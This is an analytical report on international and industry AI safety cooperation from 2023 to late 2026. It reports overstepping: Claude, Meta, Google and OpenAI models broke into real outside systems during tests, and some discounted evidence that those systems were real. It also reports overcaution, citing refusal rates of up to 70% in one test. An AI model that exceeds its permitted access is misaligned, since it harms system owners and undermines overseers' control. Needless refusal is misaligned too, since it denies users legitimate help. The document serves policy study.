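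The fourth step is the most relevant to safety. A model may refuse a question about a dangerous subject, or do badly because the prompt suits a different model. An evaluator who stops there will record a low score for an ability the model has. The guide therefore recommends adjusting the prompts over several runs and writing down every change. Institutes in two countries that both do this are less likely to reach opposite conclusions about the same model for purely technical reasons.

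The guide does not cover tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It also leaves out propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, even though the ministers in Seoul two years earlier had specifically worried about a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Nor does it cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator can't use it to determine what score would make a model too dangerous to release, which is the question the ministers had promised to take up.

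This has innocent explanations. New evaluators usually start with automated tests, and the members point to existing guidance on several of the subjects they left out. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they also chose agents as a priority for their next guides. Still, the network took 20 months to produce a first guide on one of the less contentious parts of its field, while developers were replacing their best models every few months.

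### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, a product of the Bletchley period, has kept its focus on safety and the word in its title. A large group of experts, led by the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. An interim version, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, under the current name, came out about a week before the Paris summit. Two shorter updates followed in late 2025, and a second full edition in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

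The report still came out on the summits' schedule as the summits moved away from its subject. It could do so because it requires very little of governments. Scientists write it, and its findings don't oblige any government to restrict a company or reveal a secret. The report has had some influence, since Kyle cited it when he told parliament that models themselves might become a source of danger. But although the Seoul ministers formally looked forward to the first full edition, the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention the report.

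### Decay or survival?

Chatham House argues that cooperation has decayed and considers substantive cooperation on AI "near impossible" at present. The United States can regulate its own companies and sees no reason to accept international limits on them, while China won't let outsiders examine its models' confidential weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Each country fears losing a race for a decisive advantage. Chatham House expects durable governance to emerge only from a crisis that makes inaction worse than agreement.

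According to Kommersant, Stanford University's AI100 project, which reviews the state of AI every five years, found in November 2026 that international talks since Bletchley had brought no progress on safety. The project also found that the declarations had no legal force and that discussion had shifted towards economic benefits.

This describes the summits well, but "decay" implies that cooperation had once been strong, and in 2023 governments had agreed to little beyond studying the problem together. Unlike CoCom's members, they had no veto over each other to give up. Apart from the language, the main loss was the plan for thresholds, the only plan that might eventually have required a government to stop a company from releasing an AI system.

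On another reading, cooperation survived by becoming technical. The best evidence is that the network kept all ten members after a hostile government took office in the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies. Institutionalists would expect this. The narrower agenda may also have helped, since American officials in 2025 could defend a network for measurement but could hardly have defended one of safety institutes.

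However, a network that publishes voluntary guidance would probably survive even if its members were not worried. Better evidence would be members testing models for the dangers they named in 2024, or a developer changing its plans because of their joint findings. Judging by the published record up to July 2026, the network had partly taken on a new purpose, helping governments and businesses adopt AI with confidence. The skills this requires overlap with those needed to detect a dangerous model, so members could return to the original purpose if they wanted to.

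China's absence from the network is the largest weakness in the case that cooperation will survive. China signed the summit declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and by early 2025 it had set up a rough equivalent of a safety institute, but it has not joined the network. After Seoul, the summits still brought American and Chinese officials together but largely avoided discussing catastrophic risk. The network kept the experts who could help define a dangerous level of capability, but any threshold they agreed on would not cover Chinese developers.

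## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

In April 2026, less than two months after the New Delhi declaration, Anthropic held back a model because it was so good at hacking. Over the summer, several companies disclosed that their models had entered real computer systems during tests. By late November, the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and nine governments had signed a declaration that lists loss of control among the dangers. Alarm at these events probably explains some of this cooperation, but Trump and Xi had planned their meeting before the summer disclosures, and trade was high on their agenda. Neither government has explained how the warning channel will work.

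### A restricted model and a summer of disclosures

In April, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their software, but did not release it to the public. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them.

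The summer disclosures concerned things that models had already done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models breaking into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reports that in June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed.

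Ministers meeting in Seoul two years earlier had discussed loss of control over AI as a possibility, and these incidents made it look less hypothetical. They also crossed borders. An American company's model accidentally entered an Australian government system. If the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for espionage.

The UN held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, before most of the disclosures. The General Assembly had decided in August 2025 to hold it, so the alarm of 2026 can't explain it. All UN members can take part, which makes it the broadest of the year's forums, but it can't make binding rules and its mandate leaves out military AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing from the American think tank Brookings, covers that season's meetings.

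### The Security Council meeting

France convened a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on September 23, and the heads of three AI companies came to ask for rules. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI".

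Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to check what frontier models can do and whether others are keeping their commitments. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting one. Amodei and Altman also wanted incident reporting.

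The third executive, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, was less comfortable with the mood. His company hosts AI models for other developers, and in July it was hit by a cyberattack involving an autonomous AI agent. Delangue concluded that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. But he warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions, and thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

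All three men had commercial interests in what they recommended. Common standards would bind Anthropic and OpenAI but also their competitors, and Hugging Face benefits when developers share their models openly. These interests don't make the warnings insincere, since a developer that would choose to be safe if it could count on its rivals to do the same, as in part of Han and colleagues' race model, has good reason to ask for rules.

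Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the council that the executives were right and that governments could not leave the problem to them. He promised to make controlling AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. ABC News and Xinhua report speeches and proposals from the meeting, but no commitment by the council.

### The American and Chinese positions

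The United States opposed new global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. He instead offered allies a share in the technology's benefits. Kratsios had told the same council a year earlier that the United States rejected international control of AI, so the incidents had not changed the American position on this point.

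He could hold that position without denying the danger. Later that month the administration signed a set of voluntary commitments with American AI companies, the White House Accord, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to talk with China about checking advanced systems before release. The administration objected to global institutions and to anything that would slow development. One reasonable argument for this is that a global limit nobody can verify would mostly restrain the countries that obeyed it. But an American rule can't protect Australia from a model trained in China, or help China determine whether an intrusion from the United States was an accident.

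A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on September 28 that the UN should have the central role in a fair system of AI governance, Xinhua reported. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against forming an "us-vs.-them clique" that forced others to take sides, and recommended open-source models, in which China specialises.

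Chinese officials use "shared rules" to mean joint protection against accidents and misuse, but also an end to the American export controls that keep the best AI chips out of China. When Xi met Trump at the White House on September 24, he said the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua. A government might sincerely want both, but China would gain from the end of export controls even if AI were perfectly safe.

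### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The U.S. and Chinese governments published the results of Xi's visit on September 25 and 26. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both versions. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that China had agreed to use the term too. The Chinese text calls the technology AI. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November".

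The dialogue may have already met, depending on what counts as a meeting. On September 20, before the summit, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York, where their teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry considers this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. That explains why both governments called the November session the "next" one.

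It is unclear whether the November session took place. On November 11 the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported that Bessent had said the United States had begun a new round of AI dialogue with China. But on November 17 EconoTimes noted that neither government had announced a date, and a week later Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the session as due that month. If it took place in the last days of November, it attracted very little attention.

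The channel is even less well defined. Bessent has said that it should let either government warn the other promptly about a serious incident, but in November he was still describing it as something the two countries were setting up. EconoTimes finds that public statements leave out the most important details:

- who staffs the channel
- how serious an incident must be before a government has to report it
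- what the other government should do when it receives a warning

Without a shared threshold, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes. For example, an American model being tested might get into a Chinese power company's network. If both governments have agreed to warn each other of any unauthorised entry into critical infrastructure, an early message makes an innocent explanation more believable, and silence is suspicious. If they haven't, officials in Washington may spend hours arguing about whether to admit anything. Either way, they can only send a warning if the company notices the incident and tells them.

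The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow opened ten weeks after the two governments agreed to it. Ten weeks after the AI channel was announced, there is no public sign that it is working. The comparison is a little unfair, because the hotline's designers only had to connect two capitals and could let the leaders decide when to use it. An AI channel could also start as a secure line between two named offices, whose staff could agree later on criteria for using it.

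Even a perfect channel would help only after something had gone wrong, so Abiri thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's expected agenda included pre-release checks and human authority over consequential decisions, but EconoTimes notes that China's public summary mentioned neither. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, although he expects distrust to get in the way.

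### The Paris Declaration

On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed a far more detailed text in Paris. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

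The signatories restored much of what the summit declarations had dropped. They want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and "model misalignment, including loss of control". Britain signed, although it had refused to sign the last declaration drafted in Paris.

Some of the commitments respond directly to the summer's incidents. Developers promise to build ways to shut down the models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The break-ins happened during tests, which rules about released products might not have covered. Developers also commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks and, where appropriate, to supporting independent evaluation. Governments promise whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

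The wording is surprisingly weak on incident reporting, which the break-ins made most urgent. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing information about them quickly, and exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help, but no government has to report anything to another. The text also sets no deadlines or penalties, and it includes no test result that would require a developer to stop. Companies must comply with safety standards only where national authorities have set or recognised them.

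Neither the United States nor China signed, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but because their home government did not, none of the signatory governments is the main regulator of the strongest models. Only five of the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley took part.

The declaration's signatories propose a new role for NAAIMES, the renamed network of safety institutes. They say it can help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare across countries. This modestly supports the institutionalist view that members who keep an organisation through a quiet period can turn to it when they are frightened again. But only four of the network's ten members signed, so the other six, including the United States, have not agreed to use it this way.

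### Shenzhen and the chip rule

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for the two countries to prevent risks from AI and always keep it under human control, Xinhua reported. The next day Trump told journalists that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to Sputnik.

Bessent was more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a ship's automatic defences against an incoming missile, and the second might not. Either would go further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump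 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

A new American rule on AI chips took effect on the day of the summit. The Commerce Department had announced it three days earlier, while officials were preparing for the meeting. Earlier controls had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on chips in other countries. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

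Bessent saw no contradiction. He said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. Rivals can compete and still agree on safety, as the American and Soviet navies did. But the navies' rules did not limit either side's strength, while access to chips affects how strong China's AI can become. Chinese officials who think the United States uses safety as an excuse to hold China back now have an example to cite, and may be slower to share technical information.

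### Pax Silica

The United States has cooperated more readily with allies against China. Pax Silica, an American-led group, aims to secure the supply chains for AI, including chips and the minerals and equipment needed to make them. By mid-November, the United States and nine other members had signed the San Francisco Declaration. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes it as a plan to coordinate more closely on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chain security. The Chinese state newspaper cites the *Financial Times*, which called it an effort to "protect AI supply chains from China". China's foreign ministry responded that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form exclusive circles around it, Yicai reported.

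This is cooperation against a threat from an adversary, like CoCom's export controls. It doesn't depend on anyone worrying about loss of control, so it could continue if concern about accidents faded. It might grow if members came to see AI mainly as a source of national power. It could also lose its purpose if relations with China improved while AI became more dangerous.

Having an adversary has not led the group to make binding commitments either. The Spanish think tank Elcano observed in January that the group's founding declaration set out shared principles but no mechanism for carrying them out. American export controls have much more force, but the United States can impose them alone.

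| Agreement | Who agreed | Main obligation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 25–26 | United States, China | Meet again by the end of November and set up a line for warnings | Staff, a threshold for warnings, a procedure for responding |
| Paris Declaration, November 9 | Nine governments, nine companies | Disclose known risks, build means of shutdown, protect whistleblowers | The United States, China, deadlines, penalties |
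| San Francisco Declaration (Pax Silica), November | United States and nine others | Coordinate on technology and supply chains | China, which it is partly aimed at |
| Military AI understanding, November 19 | United States, China | Keep humans involved in at least major military actions | A detailed public text, a definition of "major", any means of checking |

### Did cooperation follow public concern?

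If public alarm drove cooperation, public concern should rise before governments act and fall before they lose interest. The first prediction fits the record. In the Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year ChatGPT became widely known and Britain held the Bletchley summit. An Ipsos survey of about 30 countries found a similar rise, from 39% to 52%, in the share of people who said AI products made them nervous.

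The second half doesn't fit the polling. Pew's figure was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, so Americans were about as worried when Vice President Vance spoke in Paris as they had been at the time of Bletchley. The US government changed its position without a matching change in public opinion. Downs's theory of fading attention could still be partly right, because people can tell a pollster that they worry about AI and hardly think about it for the rest of the year, and these polls measure only worry, which is one part of salience.

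Comparing countries doesn't support the theory either. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, among the highest shares in the survey, but neither government signed the Paris Declaration. South Korea had the lowest share, 16%, yet it hosted the 2024 summit that produced the most specific warning about loss of control.

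Polls make it hard to tell how much the incidents of 2026 changed public opinion. An AP-NORC poll in October found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, but Pew asked a different question. "Concern" covers jobs, privacy and schoolwork as well as catastrophe, and someone worried about losing a job may have no view on an incident channel.

The fears of a few officials and executives are probably a better guide. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared AI with the dawn of the atomic age at the meeting France had convened, and weeks later his government hosted the signing in Paris. This fits Burton-Chellew and colleagues' finding that cooperation depends on who is in danger. But Barrot's statement is weaker evidence than a poll, since ministers who want an agreement have a reason to sound alarmed.

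### The trade truce and the summit calendar

Diplomacy already under way is a strong alternative explanation for the US–China agreements. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) records that when Trump visited Beijing in May, he invited Xi to the White House for September 24 and was likely to meet him four times that year. AI was already on the agenda. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) credits the May meeting with bringing AI into a more practical framework for talks. The alarm over Mythos in April could have influenced that meeting, but the summer disclosures came too late to do so.

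Both leaders also wanted to avoid renewed conflict over trade. CSIS thinks Beijing hoped to extend the truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. At the September summit, the AI channel was part of a package with a two-month extension of the truce, Chinese purchases of American coal, and a plan for better communication between the two militaries, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Leaders who meet four times in a year need something to announce each time, and a promise to set up a channel is easy to make and looks responsible.

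But trade doesn't explain why the leaders promised a channel for AI incidents. They could have announced a general dialogue on AI, and an incident channel makes most sense after a summer of incidents. The Security Council meeting didn't produce the idea either, since Berkowitz reports that Bessent was already working on the channel during the trade talks the weekend before. So the leaders probably met because of the calendar and the truce, and the incidents influenced what they agreed to do about AI.

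The Paris Declaration is better evidence that alarm matters. Its signatories received no tariff cuts, and they restored the language on loss of control that the New Delhi text had left out nine months earlier. But they were a small, self-selected group, and governments that weren't worried about AI could stay away. The declaration therefore shows that some governments wanted to act, but it is very weak evidence of whether governments in general had become more worried.

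Because the AI dialogue is attached to trade talks, it may continue even if officials stop worrying about AI, with staff who already know one another. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the working groups looked like an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". But if the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue could end too, however dangerous AI has become. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was less exposed to this risk because its yearly reviews were not part of any other negotiation.

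The arrangement also depends on Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the countries would never have a problem. Walt's research on alliances suggests the arrangement may not outlast them, since new leaders often drop their predecessors' commitments. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already see the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the détente.

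### No test yet

None of the new agreements has been through a period of calm. The oldest is ten weeks old, and governments made all of them while the incidents were still in the news. They are evidence that frightened governments can agree on something, which the summits of 2023 and 2024 had already shown.

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government dialogue on AI, but they held no second round before the American administration changed. The present dialogue could stall in the same way, though it has more support from top leaders and a specific task, which is to build a channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.

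## Safety cooperation between competing AI companies

A government can't warn another about an AI incident, or test a model before its release, unless the company that built the model cooperates. The leading companies are competitors, but they have worked together on safety since 2023. They share information about threats, and in 2025 two of them tested each other's models. But some companies have also weakened their promises to hold back dangerous models, citing competition as a reason. After the incidents of 2026, executives began to call for a joint slowdown. Chatbot subscribers then sued four of the companies for colluding.

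### What a company gains and loses

A serious accident at one AI company could bring strict rules on all of them, so each has some reason to want the others to be careful. Sharing information also saves them work. A prompt that tricks one model into explaining how to make a nerve agent may work on a rival's model too, so every company benefits if the first to discover the trick tells the rest.

Delaying a model for more testing is much more expensive, because the company can lose customers as well as investors who paid high prices in the expectation of rapid growth. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman said OpenAI would put off its stock market listing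 until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

The fear of shared punishment is only as strong as the threat of regulation. That threat has been weak in the United States because President Trump has opposed new safety rules even after the incidents.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

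Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes guidance on safety practices and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and worrying new capabilities. The members keep most of what they exchange confidential, so outsiders can't tell how well the agreement works. The forum doesn't inspect its members or require them to delay anything, which helps explain why it survived the politics of 2025.

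The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. If the company could not do so, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

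METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025. That left eight of the 20 signatories without one, including Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Several of the 12 published theirs within days of the Paris summit, so the deadline seems to have worked even though the summit had turned to other subjects. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline only with a draft, and took six months to publish the revised version it had promised within three.

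The signatories also promised to be open about their models' capabilities and risks. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them.

A California law has since made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. From January 2026, it required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and explain any significant change to it. These companies must publish a framework whether or not their executives are worried, but they can decide how strict it is.

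### Promises that became conditional

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and check that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

The clause is more honest than a promise the company would quietly break, and it gives outsiders a chance to object. But it could also let one careless developer lower the standard for everyone. Some teams in Han and colleagues' race model behave the same way, starting out safely and then copying their rival's last move.

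Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its policy and dropped a promise it had made in 2023 not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It now said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead.

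Anthropic gave three other reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had turned towards growth and competitiveness. And one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that Anthropic expected future models to need, especially those against theft by a hostile state. The first of these reasons fits Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, in which cooperation failed when players didn't know where the danger began.

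Both companies changed their promises because of what they expected others to do, not because their concern had faded. Neither said that the danger had shrunk, and a company can be as worried as ever and still decide that its own restraint would achieve nothing.

A weaker promise doesn't always lead to riskier behaviour. Two months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, although neither the Seoul commitments nor California law required it to. Still, investors can more easily pressure a company that decides case by case than one that has committed itself in advance.

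### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. Each company gave the other access through an API, the connection that lets customers' software use a model, and switched off some of the usual safeguards so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

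Each company published unflattering findings about the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too readily helped simulated users with dangerous requests, such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, refused far less often but made more mistakes. But Anthropic also judged o3 to be at least as well behaved as its own models in most respects.

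Anthropic and OpenAI ran this exercise while governments were losing interest in AI safety, so it didn't depend on governments being alarmed. It also survived a commercial dispute. Shortly before the companies published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. However, the exercise required little of either company. Every model was already on sale, so neither risked a delayed release, and neither had to repeat the exercise.

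Early in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal arrangement, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The companies and their lawyers considered a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for weaknesses and dangers, according to a summary by the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and neither could have kept the other's data. They got as far as drafting contracts but then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026).

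Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, suggests some possible reasons a company might refuse to let rivals test its models. A tester learns where a model is weak and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. A company that refuses the tests also avoids receiving a written warning from a competitor that could be costly in court. Elon Musk said that if a company released a model after such a warning and it then caused harm, "the liability in that case would be enormous".

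These obstacles are real, but none had stopped the 2025 exercise. The liability argument is also weaker for a deal that excluded unreleased models, since the warning would arrive after release, although a company that kept selling the model could still face liability. The difference was that the agreement would have been binding, so each company would have had to keep its model open to the other's testers even when that became inconvenient.

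### Calls for a joint slowdown

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly calling for an international body to make restraint possible. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI wanted this body to be able to coordinate a slowdown in frontier development "when needed". Anthropic had made a similar argument a week earlier. Both companies worried that AI systems doing AI research could improve their successors faster than people could check them.

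In July more than 1,200 researchers, engineers and executives from frontier companies signed a statement on the pace of AI development. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. The signatories asked the American government to support an international framework that would let countries decide together when to slow automated AI research. They described an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

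That phrase describes a collective action problem well, and it comes from people who face the problem every day. But the signatories did not promise to slow down themselves. Washington declined, and the statement committed them to nothing in that case.

On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging the companies to coordinate. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed the idea. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing an industry standards body before the essay appeared. Three days after the essay, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was working on safety with its two main rivals.

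### The antitrust dispute

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Musk's Grok chatbot. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). On behalf of all paid subscribers in the United States, they want triple damages and a court order to stop the coordination.

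The plaintiffs rely on what executives said in public and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the plaintiffs treat as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver, which the plaintiffs treat as evidence that the companies went ahead anyway.

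The companies can answer that an executive who says a slowdown would be good has not yet agreed to one, and a court will want to see an agreement. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if the companies had promised each other to delay particular models.

The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own for safety, and object only to companies slowing down together. But the July signatories said that competition prevents companies from slowing down alone. If both are right, the law forbids the only kind of slowdown that companies might carry out.

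A safety motive may not be enough of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court replied, in effect, that an association can't defend a limit on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. One of the anonymous experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason regulators may not be able to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

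Most of the Chamber's contributors opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. One contributor warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department would challenge a particular plan. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set a useful precedent for guidance in 2014, when they assured companies that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

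Politicians have been less patient with the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies one. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted that companies were sincere when they asked for regulation and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of big technology companies agree. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, though it also proposes a way to structure safety talks.

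Suspicion of safety agreements between AI companies is reasonable, because a joint slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead, and an exemption written during a scare could outlast it and protect a cartel. But people in this dispute are confusing two kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably share test methods and warnings under existing law, especially with a letter from the Justice Department. An agreement on when to release models, or how fast to improve them, is legally dangerous without government involvement. Antitrust law therefore pushes companies towards the kind of cooperation that CoCom's members kept after the Cold War. Those members kept common technical standards but gave up their veto over each other's sales.

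### The White House Accord

Trump had dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", but on September 29 he hosted executives at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this accord and November's Paris Declaration.

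The text fills about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control, which resemble the way large companies check their own accounts. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. On December 3 they and the government's AI task force added dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

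| Layer | Its job | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by December 31, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal safety team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems | Form the team by December 31 |
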